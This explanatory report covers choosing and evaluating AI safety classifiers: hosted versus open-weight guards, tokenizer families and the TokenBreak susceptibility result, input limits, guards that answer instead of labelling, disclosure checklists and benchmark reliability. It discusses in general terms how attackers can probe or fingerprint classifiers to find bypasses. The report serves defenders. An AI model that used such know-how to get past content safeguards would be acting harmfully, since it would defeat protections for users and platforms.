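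Microsoft takes nearly the opposite position. It encourages customers to try to bypass the restrictions on its AI systems if they work within their own accounts and report what they find. It doesn't require advance approval for tests of its Azure cloud. It forbids extracting model weights, going further than a first proof that a flaw exists, and running automated tests that generate "excessive traffic". It may also interrupt a valid test. These rules permit a good deal of adversarial testing, though perhaps not millions of queries.

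With a downloaded model, no provider has to carry the traffic or approve the test, so the buyer can attack its own copy as hard as it likes. (The licence may still restrict how the buyer uses the model.)

### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this principle to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-made system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to making secrecy the main protection because it gives false confidence and keeps out the critics who would have found the flaws.

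This reasoning doesn't show that a public classifier is at least as safe as a private one, because a cipher is safe to publish only when it has a secret key, and a classifier has no key. If an enemy captures a cipher machine, its owner can change the key so that the captured machine can't read new messages. A classifier's parameters determine every verdict, so anyone who has them can find out in advance what it will do with a given message.

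Outside scrutiny also improves a classifier less than it improves a cipher. When critics find a flaw in a cipher, its designers may be able to produce a version with no known flaws. Every classifier makes mistakes, and retraining removes some but may add others. Hall and colleagues note that disclosure can also make an AI system itself less useful, because people who know the measure it uses can game it. They know of no good parallel in security research.

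So the principle doesn't show that publishing a classifier's weights is harmless, but it is still useful for planning, because secrecy often fails. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that an insider may leak the model, or someone may extract it from a device that runs it. A buyer should therefore design the product assuming that attackers have the classifier, whether or not it is hosted. At the bank, the system that stores payment records should give the assistant only the logged-in customer's data, so that a message that fools the classifier can't expose another customer's payments.

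### What is worth keeping private?

A buyer of an open-weight model can still keep several things secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, sets two conditions for any secret that a defence depends on. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. None of the secrets that a classifier's buyer can keep meets both conditions, as an encryption key does, but some come closer than others.

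**Which model the bank uses** is a weak secret, because there are only a few dozen likely candidates and companies often name their choice in public, as Mistral did for its product Vibe. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) found that outsiders could test whether a system was using any of four candidate guard models. If the name leaks, replacing the model means choosing, testing and installing another. Keeping the name private is still sensible, since it takes no effort and may delay a casual attacker, but the bank shouldn't count it as a layer of defence.

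The bank can change the **threshold** in seconds, so it easily meets the first condition. But an outsider can estimate the threshold from what the application blocks, and hiding it protects only against messages that score close to it. If the model gives a harmful message a score of 0.05, the message will pass at any threshold the bank's customers would tolerate. Changing the threshold also often adds errors, since lowering it flags more harmless messages and raising it misses more harmful ones.

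A buyer who supplies its own policy can reword it if it leaks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* lists changing the policy over time as one way to hinder an outsider who is trying to copy a guard. But most products have to tell users what they forbid, so an attacker can guess much of the policy.

**Further training on private data** is the most valuable of the four. Once the bank has trained its copy on its own labelled messages, that copy no longer gives the same verdicts as the public version, so an attack that works on the public version may not work on the bank's. An attacker can still learn about the private version, but only by querying the bank's assistant, where the bank can watch. The bank can also retrain if the files leak, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* finds that this takes fewer resources for a small encoder than for a reasoning guard, which needs newly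 written chains of thought whenever the policy changes. The protection is only partial, because the trained copy starts from the public parameters and light training probably leaves many of the original weaknesses. It is also lost if the bank puts the classifier inside a phone app, since every customer then has the files.

### When each option is better

A hosted service suits a buyer whose rules match the provider's categories and whose data can leave the organisation. It especially suits a small company with nobody to run a model and replace it when someone finds a weakness. An open-weight classifier that no one maintains will be worse than a hosted one that its provider keeps improving. The company should still keep a few hundred labelled messages and run them through the service regularly, because these tests may be its only warning that the service has changed.

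An open-weight classifier is the better choice if the text is too sensitive to send out, if the buyer needs rules that no provider offers, or if the buyer has to show an auditor that last year's test still applies to the model in use. The gaming forum with its rule against selling cheats and the bank's output check are both such cases. But a buyer who downloads a popular model, leaves it at the default settings and never tests it with attacks gives attackers an advantage and gains nothing in return, because it hasn't used its access to the model.

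An application that faces determined attackers with a lot to gain needs more than one check. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers and also trains its main models to respond safely. A smaller buyer could run a public classifier first and add a hosted service or a privately trained model, so that an attacker can practice undetected against only one of the two. Using both causes more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and the application blocks whatever either one flags, it could block up to 4% of harmless messages.

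## What does the model family reveal about a classifier's weaknesses?

The model family determines how a classifier splits text into tokens, and often how much text it can process, which languages it handles and what kind of prompt it needs. A buyer can look all of this up before running any tests. The family is a much poorer guide to accuracy, because two publishers can train very different classifiers from the same base model.

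### How a tokenizer splits a word

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, each with its own number, and the model receives only the numbers. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* describes three common ways to build the vocabulary: byte pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece and Unigram. Suppose the training text contains "hug" 10 times, "hugs" 5 times, "bug" 6 times and "sun" 4 times, and the tokenizer must then split "hugs".

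BPE starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Here "u" and "g" occur together 21 times, more than any other pair, so the first new piece is "ug". If training stopped there, BPE would split "hugs" into h + ug + s.

WordPiece also starts with letters, but it favours pairs whose parts seldom occur apart:

score = count of the pair / (count of the first piece × count of the second piece)

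The pair "ug" scores 21 / (25 × 21), or 0.040, and "gs" scores 5 / (21 × 5), or 0.048, so the first new piece is "gs". WordPiece treats the "s" at the start of "sun" as a different piece. To split a word, WordPiece takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then repeats this on the rest, so "hugs" becomes h + u + gs.

Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes those that matter least for encoding the training text, until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* explains that it never removes single characters, so it can still split any word made of them. To split a word, Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. If the candidates are all the shorter strings inside the four words, they occur 155 times in total, of which "hug" accounts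 for 15 and "s" for 9. The split hug + s then scores 15/155 × 9/155, or 0.0056. The next best splits, hu + gs and h + ugs, score 0.0031 each, so Unigram chooses hug + s.

A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces, and "hugs" may well be one of them. The three methods differ more on rarer words.

### Finding the tokenizer type, and what it is worth

To find out which type of tokenizer a model on Hugging Face uses, a buyer can open `tokenizer.json` in the model's list of files and look for `type` under `model`. It is normally BPE, WordPiece or Unigram. If `tokenizer.json` is missing, `config.json` gives the model type, and Hugging Face's documentation for that type usually names the tokenizer.

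Checking the file is safer than guessing from a name. RoBERTa uses BPE, but the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa uses Unigram. The word "SentencePiece" doesn't show which one a model uses either, because that tool can build both kinds. The page data for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* list the model type as `deberta-v2`, although Meta built it on a version of DeBERTa-v3. Both labels are correct, because v3 models run on code written for v2.

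The tokenizer type matters to buyers mainly because of one result from the security company HiddenLayer. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that a classifier's model family predicted whether it was susceptible to a kind of text change. Classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa were susceptible, while those based on DeBERTa-v2 and v3 resisted it. Other researchers have reported that a detector with a Unigram tokenizer can misclassify too.

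The advice to prefer DeBERTa-v2 and v3 is based on their use of Unigram. It is sensible for a buyer choosing between two encoders that do equally well on its own traffic, since the one with Unigram may better resist one kind of text change at no extra cost. Unigram doesn't protect against other kinds of attack or make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. Meta evidently didn't consider it sufficient, because it modified the tokenizer for Prompt Guard 2 to resist attacks on tokenization, even though the first version was already a DeBERTa model. A buyer who already runs a BERT classifier needn't replace it for this reason alone, since Schulz and colleagues also present an added defence that works without retraining.

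The HiddenLayer result covers only encoder families, so it isn't evidence about generative guards. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss all use forms of BPE. A buyer who rejected every model that uses BPE would rule out nearly every generative guard because of tests on a different kind of model.

### How much text fits

Llama Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 350 to 400 English words. Most chat messages fit, but a web page or contract that an AI agent reads often doesn't. Depending on its settings, the software may return an error or drop everything after the limit. If it drops text, the score covers only the first part and doesn't show that the rest went unchecked. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

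Splitting text increases false alarms. Meta reports that the model catches 97.5% of English jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A document of 5,000 tokens needs about ten segments of 512 tokens. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The real figure may be lower, since errors within a document probably occur together. Long text also takes longer to check. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for a full 512-token window on an A100. *DeepContext* reports 4 milliseconds per turn of conversation on the same type of card, presumably with much shorter text.

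Generative guards can usually process more text, but a classifier's limit may be lower than its base model's. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) gives a limit of about 8,000 tokens, far below the 128,000 that its base model, Llama 3.1, supports. Qwen sets the limit to 32,768 tokens in its instructions for serving Qwen3Guard. The template, the list of harms and the conversation all have to fit within the limit. The application needs a rule for text that is too long, such as splitting it or sending it to a person, because otherwise an error could let the text through unchecked.

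### Which languages it learned

A classifier's base model strongly affects how well it handles different languages. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, and Meta built only the larger one on a multilingual model, because no multilingual version of the smaller base exists. Meta compares them by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random attack above a random harmless text. In English the two are almost equal, with an AUC of 0.998 for the larger model and 0.995 for the smaller. On the multilingual test, the larger model's AUC is 0.995 and the smaller one's is 0.942, so the smaller model ranks about 6% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.5% for the larger. The larger model's evaluation covers only eight languages.

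The publisher's own training also affects a classifier's weaknesses. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian 3.2 5B only on English, according to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta advises using English for any text sent with an image to Llama Guard 4.

*Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, a summary of the documentation for NVIDIA's newer guard, notes that the model's Hugging Face card gives 12 supported languages, while the card on NVIDIA's own site names nine. But NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* explains that people wrote all their prompts in English and Google Translate produced the other versions. Translations probably contain less slang, fewer spelling mistakes and less mixing of languages than real messages do, so a bank with customers who write in Turkish or Polish should test the classifier on their messages.

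### What it treats as harmful

The publisher chooses a classifier's harm categories, so they can stay the same when the base model changes. NVIDIA built its 8-billion-parameter guard on Llama and Nemotron 3 Content Safety on Google's Gemma, but used the same categories for both.

A list of categories can cause problems even when it looks comprehensive. Meta's list for Llama Guard includes "Specialized Advice", which covers financial advice, so the classifier could flag legitimate answers from the bank's assistant. Qwen3Guard has a category for the unauthorised sharing of personal data, including financial details, but it can't tell whose payments an answer contains unless the bank includes the account holder's name in the text being checked. The categories can also differ between inputs and outputs. Qwen3Guard's "Jailbreak" category applies only to inputs, which leaves eight categories for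 outputs.

Users can change some of these lists. Meta lets them rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard 4's prompt, and NVIDIA says they can add categories that its 8-billion-parameter guard was not trained on. The gaming forum could therefore try adding "selling cheats" to the list. This takes little effort, but the forum shouldn't rely on the new category until it has measured how well the classifier applies it. IBM, which also allows custom definitions, says they require testing.

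### The prompt it needs

Prompt Guard 2 takes plain text and returns a label. Generative guards need a particular prompt, which combines the base model's chat format with the publisher's instructions. To check a user's message with Llama Guard 4, the application must send it without the assistant's answer, but to check the answer, it must send both. The first line of Llama Guard 4's verdict should be "safe" or "unsafe". Nemotron Safety Guard 8B returns JSON, a structured text format. Granite Guardian returns "Yes" if it detects a risk and "No" if it doesn't, which is easy to get backwards.

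Using the wrong prompt can reduce accuracy much more for some guards than for others. When Young tried seven prompt styles on five guards, Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A buyer who swaps one guard for another should therefore also replace the prompt template and the code that reads the verdict.

### When a guard answers the request

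A guard made from a chat model can answer a request instead of labelling it. Chat training teaches the model to reply helpfully to a user's message. Further training teaches it to output a label when the message is in a particular template, but doesn't necessarily remove the earlier tendency to reply.

The further training can be light. NVIDIA started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With NVIDIA's settings, these matrices contain about 3.4 million numbers, equal to 0.04% of the model's 8.03 billion parameters. Training them can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but the classifier still contains the original chat model.

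Young found that Nemotron Safety Guard 8B answered prompts instead of labelling them in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. These figures are approximate because they come from an automated search for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

The prompt format could explain part of this. Young gave each model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions separate from the user's message. NVIDIA instead puts the instructions and the conversation in one user message, which ends with an instruction to return only JSON. IBM warns that departing from its yes/no template may lead to unexpected or harmful output. When Young tried the seven prompt styles on Nemotron, 13% to 21% of its outputs were not valid labels. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which read verdicts from Nemotron's JSON, the same model had the second-highest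 recall of the 14 models. But that comparison excluded outputs with errors and didn't report how many there were, so we can't tell from it whether the problem disappeared.

Other evidence suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. One of the seven styles imitated Nemotron's own, but the model's accuracy with it was 60.4%, no better than with the Granite style. (Young didn't include Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in that experiment.) IBM also warns that adversarial attacks can cause the same behaviour. Young hypothesises that it comes from the models' training as chat assistants, combined with safety training that wasn't robust enough. But a chat base can't be sufficient by itself, because Qwen made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from a chat model and presumably did the same for the 8-billion version, where Young reported no such failure.

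The wrong format is therefore plausibly part of the cause, and a buyer who uses the publisher's template may see lower rates than Young did. The buyer can check this by running a few hundred messages through that template and counting the replies that aren't labels.

An encoder can't fail in this way, because its final layer produces only scores. An application normally discards a generative guard's text, so a missing or false verdict is a likelier danger than a customer seeing a harmful answer. If the application only searches the reply for the word "safe", a long answer containing that word could pass as a clean result. IBM's sample code labels anything other than "Yes" or "No" as "Failed", and the application can then block the message or send it to another check.

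An application can also use the probability of the first token as its score, as Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes. This always gives a number, but it can be meaningless if the model was likely to write something other than a label. Suppose the first token has a 2% chance of being "unsafe", a 3% chance of being "safe" and a 95% chance of being the start of an ordinary answer. If the application compares only the two labels, it gets a score of 0.40, which looks like a normal verdict. The application should first check that the two labels account for most of the probability.

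### Which classifiers share a base model?

The table groups classifiers by base model because classifiers built on the same model may share its gaps in language and knowledge. It lists generations of Gemma together because they are related, although they are not the same model.

| Base model | Classifiers made from it | Tokenizer type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | The first Llama Guard and, through it, the two Aegis-Guard models | BPE |
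| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 and NVIDIA's earlier content-safety guard | BPE |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard | BPE |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | ShieldGemma (Gemma 2) and Nemotron 3 Content Safety (Gemma 3) | BPE |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Prompt Guard 1 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 | Unigram, modified in version 2 |
| BERT-base | PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT | WordPiece |

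Llama Guard 4 isn't in either Llama group because it is a cut-down version of a newer model, Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. WildGuard, MD-Judge (InternLM2), gpt-oss-safeguard (gpt-oss) and Granite Guardian (Granite) each have a base that no classifier in the table uses.

Classifiers built on the same base model can score very differently. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, PoliteGuard caught 59% of the harmful items and MetaHateBERT only 16%, though both come from BERT-base. Their publishers trained PoliteGuard to judge politeness and MetaHateBERT to detect hate speech. The gap between Qwen3Guard (84%) and DynaGuard (67%) was smaller.

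Qwen3Guard missed 16% of harmful items and DynaGuard missed 33%, but these totals don't show whether they missed the same ones. If their errors were unrelated, about 5% of harmful items would get past both. If DynaGuard missed everything that Qwen3Guard missed, the figure would be 16%, and adding DynaGuard would catch nothing extra. A shared base makes the second outcome more likely, but only an item-by-item comparison of their verdicts can show how much the errors overlap.

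Classifiers built on different base models can still make the same errors if they share training data. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Content Safety partly on the dataset it had used for its Llama-based guard. A buyer who pairs the two gets different base models and tokenizers, but any mistakes in the shared labels could affect both.

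## What should a publisher disclose, and what do publishers disclose?

A publisher should disclose enough for a team to predict where a classifier will fail. OpenAI and IBM describe what their open-weight classifiers are for and which models they are based on, but neither company's model card reports a false-positive rate or a measure of how well the classifier resists attack. OpenAI has published much fuller results for a classifier that is not available to download.

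### The contents of a vulnerability profile

A vulnerability profile lists the inputs and conditions that make a particular classifier fail, or probably would, and each item informs a decision. The publisher can supply much of the profile, but buyers have to fill in the rest with their own tests.

| What the publisher should disclose | What the buyer decides with it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and base model | Which test results apply, and which other classifiers may share its gaps |
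| Tokenizer | Whether to add a defence against altered text |
| Input limit | Whether to split long documents, and what to do with text that doesn't fit |
| Training data sources | Whether the examples and labels resemble the buyer's traffic and rules |
| Harms covered, with definitions | Whether to add a second classifier or a custom policy |
| Results by harm and language | Which messages need another check |
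| False-positive rate | How many reviewers to employ, or whether customers will put up with the errors |
| Threshold advice | Where to start when setting the threshold |
| Robustness tests | How much the rest of the system must withstand |
| Known failures | Which uses to rule out |
| Contact for reporting flaws | Whom to tell about a bypass without making it public |

The exact version matters because a newer one can be worse at the buyer's task. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. According to the model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the new version is far better at applying criteria that users write themselves. On one such test, with reasoning off, its balanced accuracy (the average of its scores on "yes" items and "no" items) rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing,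 to 84%. But its overall F1 score on safety benchmarks fell from 0.81 to 0.79, and its score on BeaverTails, the dataset that Istanbul's water utility used, fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The card's summary calls this "competitive with prior releases". A buyer who relies on the built-in harm categories might do better to keep the old version.

Definitions are more useful with examples. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the paper on version 3.0, illustrates jailbreaking with a user who asks, out of curiosity, what rules people commonly follow for their account passwords. A bank's customers might ask something very similar when choosing a password, and the bank wouldn't know to test such questions from the word "jailbreaking" alone.

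The paper also discloses an unusual amount about who labelled the data. It lists 18 annotators, all in the United States, so a buyer elsewhere has reason to check whether its own staff would label the items the same way. Three people labelled each item independently. They agreed least about jailbreaks, with an agreement score of 0.73, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the other categories of prompt, so the jailbreak labels are probably less reliable.

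A false-positive rate is important because classifiers with the same F1 score can have very different false-positive rates. OpenAI reports an F1 score of about 80% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat. Suppose 700 of 10,000 messages are harmful, close to the share in that dataset. A classifier that catches 490 of them and wrongly flags 35 harmless messages has an F1 score of 80%. Another that catches 653 and wrongly flags 280 has the same score. The first has a false-positive rate of 0.4% and the second 3%. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, the first would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day and the second about 30,000.

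### What four publishers disclose

The table compares OpenAI's and IBM's documents with the checklist. The last column gives examples of what Alibaba's Qwen team discloses about Qwen3Guard and what Meta discloses about Prompt Guard 2, and isn't a full audit of either.

| Item | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | Examples from Qwen and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and base model | gpt-oss, in two sizes | Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen: Qwen3. Meta: DeBERTa models |
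| Tokenizer | **Missing** | **Missing** | Meta: modified to resist attacks |
| Input limit | **Missing** | **Missing**, though sample code sets 8,192 tokens | Qwen: 32,768 tokens in serving instructions. Meta: 512 |
| Training data sources | **Missing** | Named dataset, paid annotators and synthetic data | Qwen: 1.19 million labelled items |
| Harms covered | Set by the buyer's policy | List with definitions | Qwen: nine categories |
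| Results by harm and language | **Missing**; overall F1 on two datasets | F1 by dataset, not by harm; English only | Meta: separate English and multilingual scores |
| False-positive rate | **Missing** | **Missing** | Meta: 97.5% recall at a rate of 1%, in English |
| Threshold advice | **Missing** | **Missing** | Qwen: a "controversial" label that buyers can treat strictly or loosely |
| Robustness tests | Chat use only | **Missing** | — |
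| Known failures | Two limitations and a warning about invented reasoning | Warnings without rates | Meta: smaller version weaker outside English |

Some gaps are easy to fill, though measuring error rates takes much more work. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard refers readers to the original gpt-oss card for architectural details, and a buyer can look up the tokenizer in the downloaded files.

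OpenAI's report looks more complete than it is. Most of its tests, including those on harmful requests, jailbreaks, languages and social bias, measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against. The bias test, for example, checks how the model answers questions about people, not whether it wrongly flags posts by one group more often than posts by another. One chat test is still relevant to classifiers. When a user's message conflicted with the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b followed the system's instructions in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for its base model. OpenAI reports that its safeguard models tended to do worse on such tests and that it doesn't yet know why.

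In the test that applied several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 44%, compared with 32% for its base model and 52% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. These scores show that the further training helped and that the public model is weaker than the private one. But the report doesn't include the policies behind any of its classification scores, so the results are hard to reproduce and a buyer can't tell how close OpenAI's policies were to the buyer's own.

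A model that accepts any policy has no single false-positive rate, but its publisher could still disclose a few sample policies and the model's error rates under each.

IBM discloses more about training and less about attacks. Its model card for Guardian warns about adversarial attacks but gives no failure rate. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes attack testing of the Granite language models, which doesn't show how Guardian would perform under attack.

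The card also leaves some doubt about whether the model covers sexual content. Its list of built-in criteria omits the category, but a later passage includes it among the harms that IBM trained the model to assess. IBM's general documentation defines the category, but its examples are for version 3.3, which takes criteria in a different form from the one on the 4.1 card. A buyer should follow the instructions for the exact version and test the model on sexual content before relying on it for that category.

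Neither OpenAI nor IBM makes it easy to report a bypass privately. OpenAI's download page for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b directs users to the ROOST Model Community, a group of safety practitioners who work through a GitHub repository. IBM's documentation also directs users to GitHub. These channels suit questions and ordinary bugs, but someone who has found a working attack needs a private address to report it to.

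### A fuller card for a classifier nobody can download

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on the training data, offline tests on stored images, online tests on live traffic, results by demographic group, trials by partner companies, how OpenAI chose the version to launch, and known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST was a launch partner, so it had an interest in the release going well.

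The classifier is a hosted service, not an open-weight model. OpenAI offers it free through its API to organisations whose applications it approves. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects such reports. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a buyer can't build its own test set, as it could for jailbreaks or insults, and may have to rely solely on the publisher's results before launch.

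The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If, hypothetically, the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 20, raising precision from 20% to about 38%. Human reviewers would look at about half as many images, which is a considerable benefit because the work can harm them.

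Results from three partners show how much a figure depends on where and how it is measured. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is the recall for one type of image. A buyer can't average these figures but can look for the partner whose traffic and procedures are most like its own. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic.

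The most troubling results are demographic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal flagged about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. An average recall figure would have hidden all of this. A buyer who knows about the gap can lower the threshold and pay for more human review, or at least avoid treating an unflagged image as safe.

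Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the disparity and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better, because their developers publish no cards. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, so their assessment isn't fully independent of the launch either. But they discuss the card's worst number at length, which would be unlikely in a promotional piece.

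Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the earlier lack of disclosure to a lack of competition. Developers choosing among hundreds of general-purpose models passed over those without reliable information, whereas a few firms dominated child safety. Competition may explain why open-weight classifiers nearly always have a card, but not why the cards omit false-positive rates, unless buyers seldom ask for them. ROOST's free moderation tool, Coop, puts some pressure on publishers by displaying a model card for every outside classifier it connects to, even if the fields are empty. A buyer can also apply pressure by filling in the checklist above and sending the publisher any rows left blank.

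### Does publishing failures help attackers?

Attackers can read a model card as easily as buyers can, and if it shows that a classifier is weak in one language, they can start there. Rodriguez and colleagues, discussing companies that fear criticism or lawsuits, argue that hiding risks "doesn't make them go away". That is a good answer to those companies, but it is less convincing when the concern is attackers, because a weakness usually does less damage when few people know about it.

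Publishing the error rates of an open-weight model only saves attackers some time, because they can measure the rates themselves. It saves buyers much more time, since each of them would otherwise have to repeat the same tests, and many would not bother. Publishing a hosted classifier's error rates gives attackers information that was harder to get, but it also informs buyers, who have no lawful way to measure error rates on child abuse images on their own.

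Publishers should openly disclose error rates, affected versions and defences, but share the exact inputs of working attacks only with people who need them to test a repair. A buyer can act on knowing that a version has a serious flaw without seeing an input that exploits it. And when a publisher fixes an open-weight model, the old copies stay in use until each buyer replaces them, so a published attack could keep working for years. This is also why the checklist includes a private contact.

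### What a bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in an AI system. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added support for AI models and datasets in 2024.

If the bank used the Istanbul water utility's compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the entry could record the copy's name, version, supplier, licence and digital fingerprint. It could also link the copy to Qwen's original, the training datasets and the software that loads the model. If somebody later found a flaw in Qwen3Guard, the bank could search its records and find every product that contains it, instead of relying on an engineer to remember that the utility's file is a copy of Qwen3Guard. A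 separate digital signature helps show that the files came from the publisher and that nobody has changed them.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials covering at least the main components. The requirement covers software in general and doesn't include the AI-specific fields, so in 2026 a buyer who wants those fields should ask for them in the contract.

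Neither format shows how well a classifier resists attack. Both have optional fields for performance figures and limitations, and SPDX also has one for the decision threshold. But a file is valid even if all these fields are empty, and neither format requires anyone to have tested the model. A publisher that fills in the performance fields will probably copy the benchmark scores from its model card.

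## How far can published benchmark scores be trusted?

Published scores can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they poorly predict which classifier on it will do best in production. A score depends on what the testers counted as harmful, how they treated borderline verdicts, and how closely the test resembled the classifier's training data. In one large comparison, treating a single label differently moves a model from first place to tenth.

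### Fourteen models ranked by recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 open-weight models on 79,331 samples. Three researchers at the AI company Domyn published it at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84.0% of the harmful samples. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 24.9%.

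The researchers conclude that larger models aren't safer. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance with only 14 models. This is a good reason not to pay for a larger model because of its size alone. But the models also differ in training, policies and how readily they flag content, and these differences could hide an effect of size.

Qwen3Guard ranks first only when its "controversial" label is counted as unsafe, as the researchers did. Counting it as safe cuts recall to 46.75% and puts the model tenth. The researchers report both results but not the false-positive rates, which can be calculated from their recall and precision figures. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 16,500 of the 35,938 harmless samples (46%) with "controversial" counted as unsafe, and about 2,500 (7%) with it counted as safe.

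The lower figure allows a fairer comparison, because gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also wrongly flagged about 7%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard caught 47% of the harmful samples and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and wrongly flagged 11%. So Qwen3Guard beat both on this test even at its more lenient setting, though by much less than the headline suggests. It didn't clearly beat NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, which had a slightly higher F1 score (76.1% against 75.6%) and wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless samples. (A chart in the paper implies higher false-positive rates for most models, but the paper's tables agree with one another, and these rates come from them.)

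### Where the samples came from

All the harmless samples, and 73% of the harmful ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence fragments from web pages. The researchers labelled a fragment unsafe if Google's Perspective API scored it above 0.5. Lowering that threshold to 0.4 would relabel 19,519 of the harmless samples, more than half, as harmful. About two-thirds of Qwen3Guard's false alarms are on samples that scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The 46% therefore partly reflects disagreement between two classifiers about borderline text, and a bank can learn little from it about false alarms on payment questions.

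The labels have another weakness. Each one averages Perspective's scores for a prompt and for the text that followed it, but the researchers tested only prompts. If the classifiers never received the text that followed, some labels are partly based on words that weren't in the classifiers' input.

RealToxicityPrompts also dominates the ranking because it supplies 85% of the samples. Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% of the harmful fragments in RealToxicityPrompts, but 92% of HarmBench and 93% of StrongREJECT, two small collections of openly harmful requests. PoliteGuard, which judges politeness, caught 61% of the fragments but only 16% of HarmBench, and it ranked three places above Llama Guard 4.

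If all four datasets counted equally, Llama Guard 4 would average 68% and PoliteGuard 40%. Qwen3Guard would drop to sixth, because it caught only 55% of StrongREJECT. But equal weights would give HarmBench's 103 samples as much influence as BeaverTails' 11,553, so they aren't necessarily better. A forum that wants to remove insults might care most about the web fragments, while a company that runs a chatbot would probably care more about the harmful requests.

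### The missing policy

gpt-oss-safeguard needs a policy with every request, so its result also depends on what the researchers wrote. They describe using "NIST category-specific policy prompts", which means policies for eight kinds of harm that they had defined within a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They did not print the prompts or explain which one they used for each harmless sample. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the model misapplied a good policy or correctly applied a poor one.

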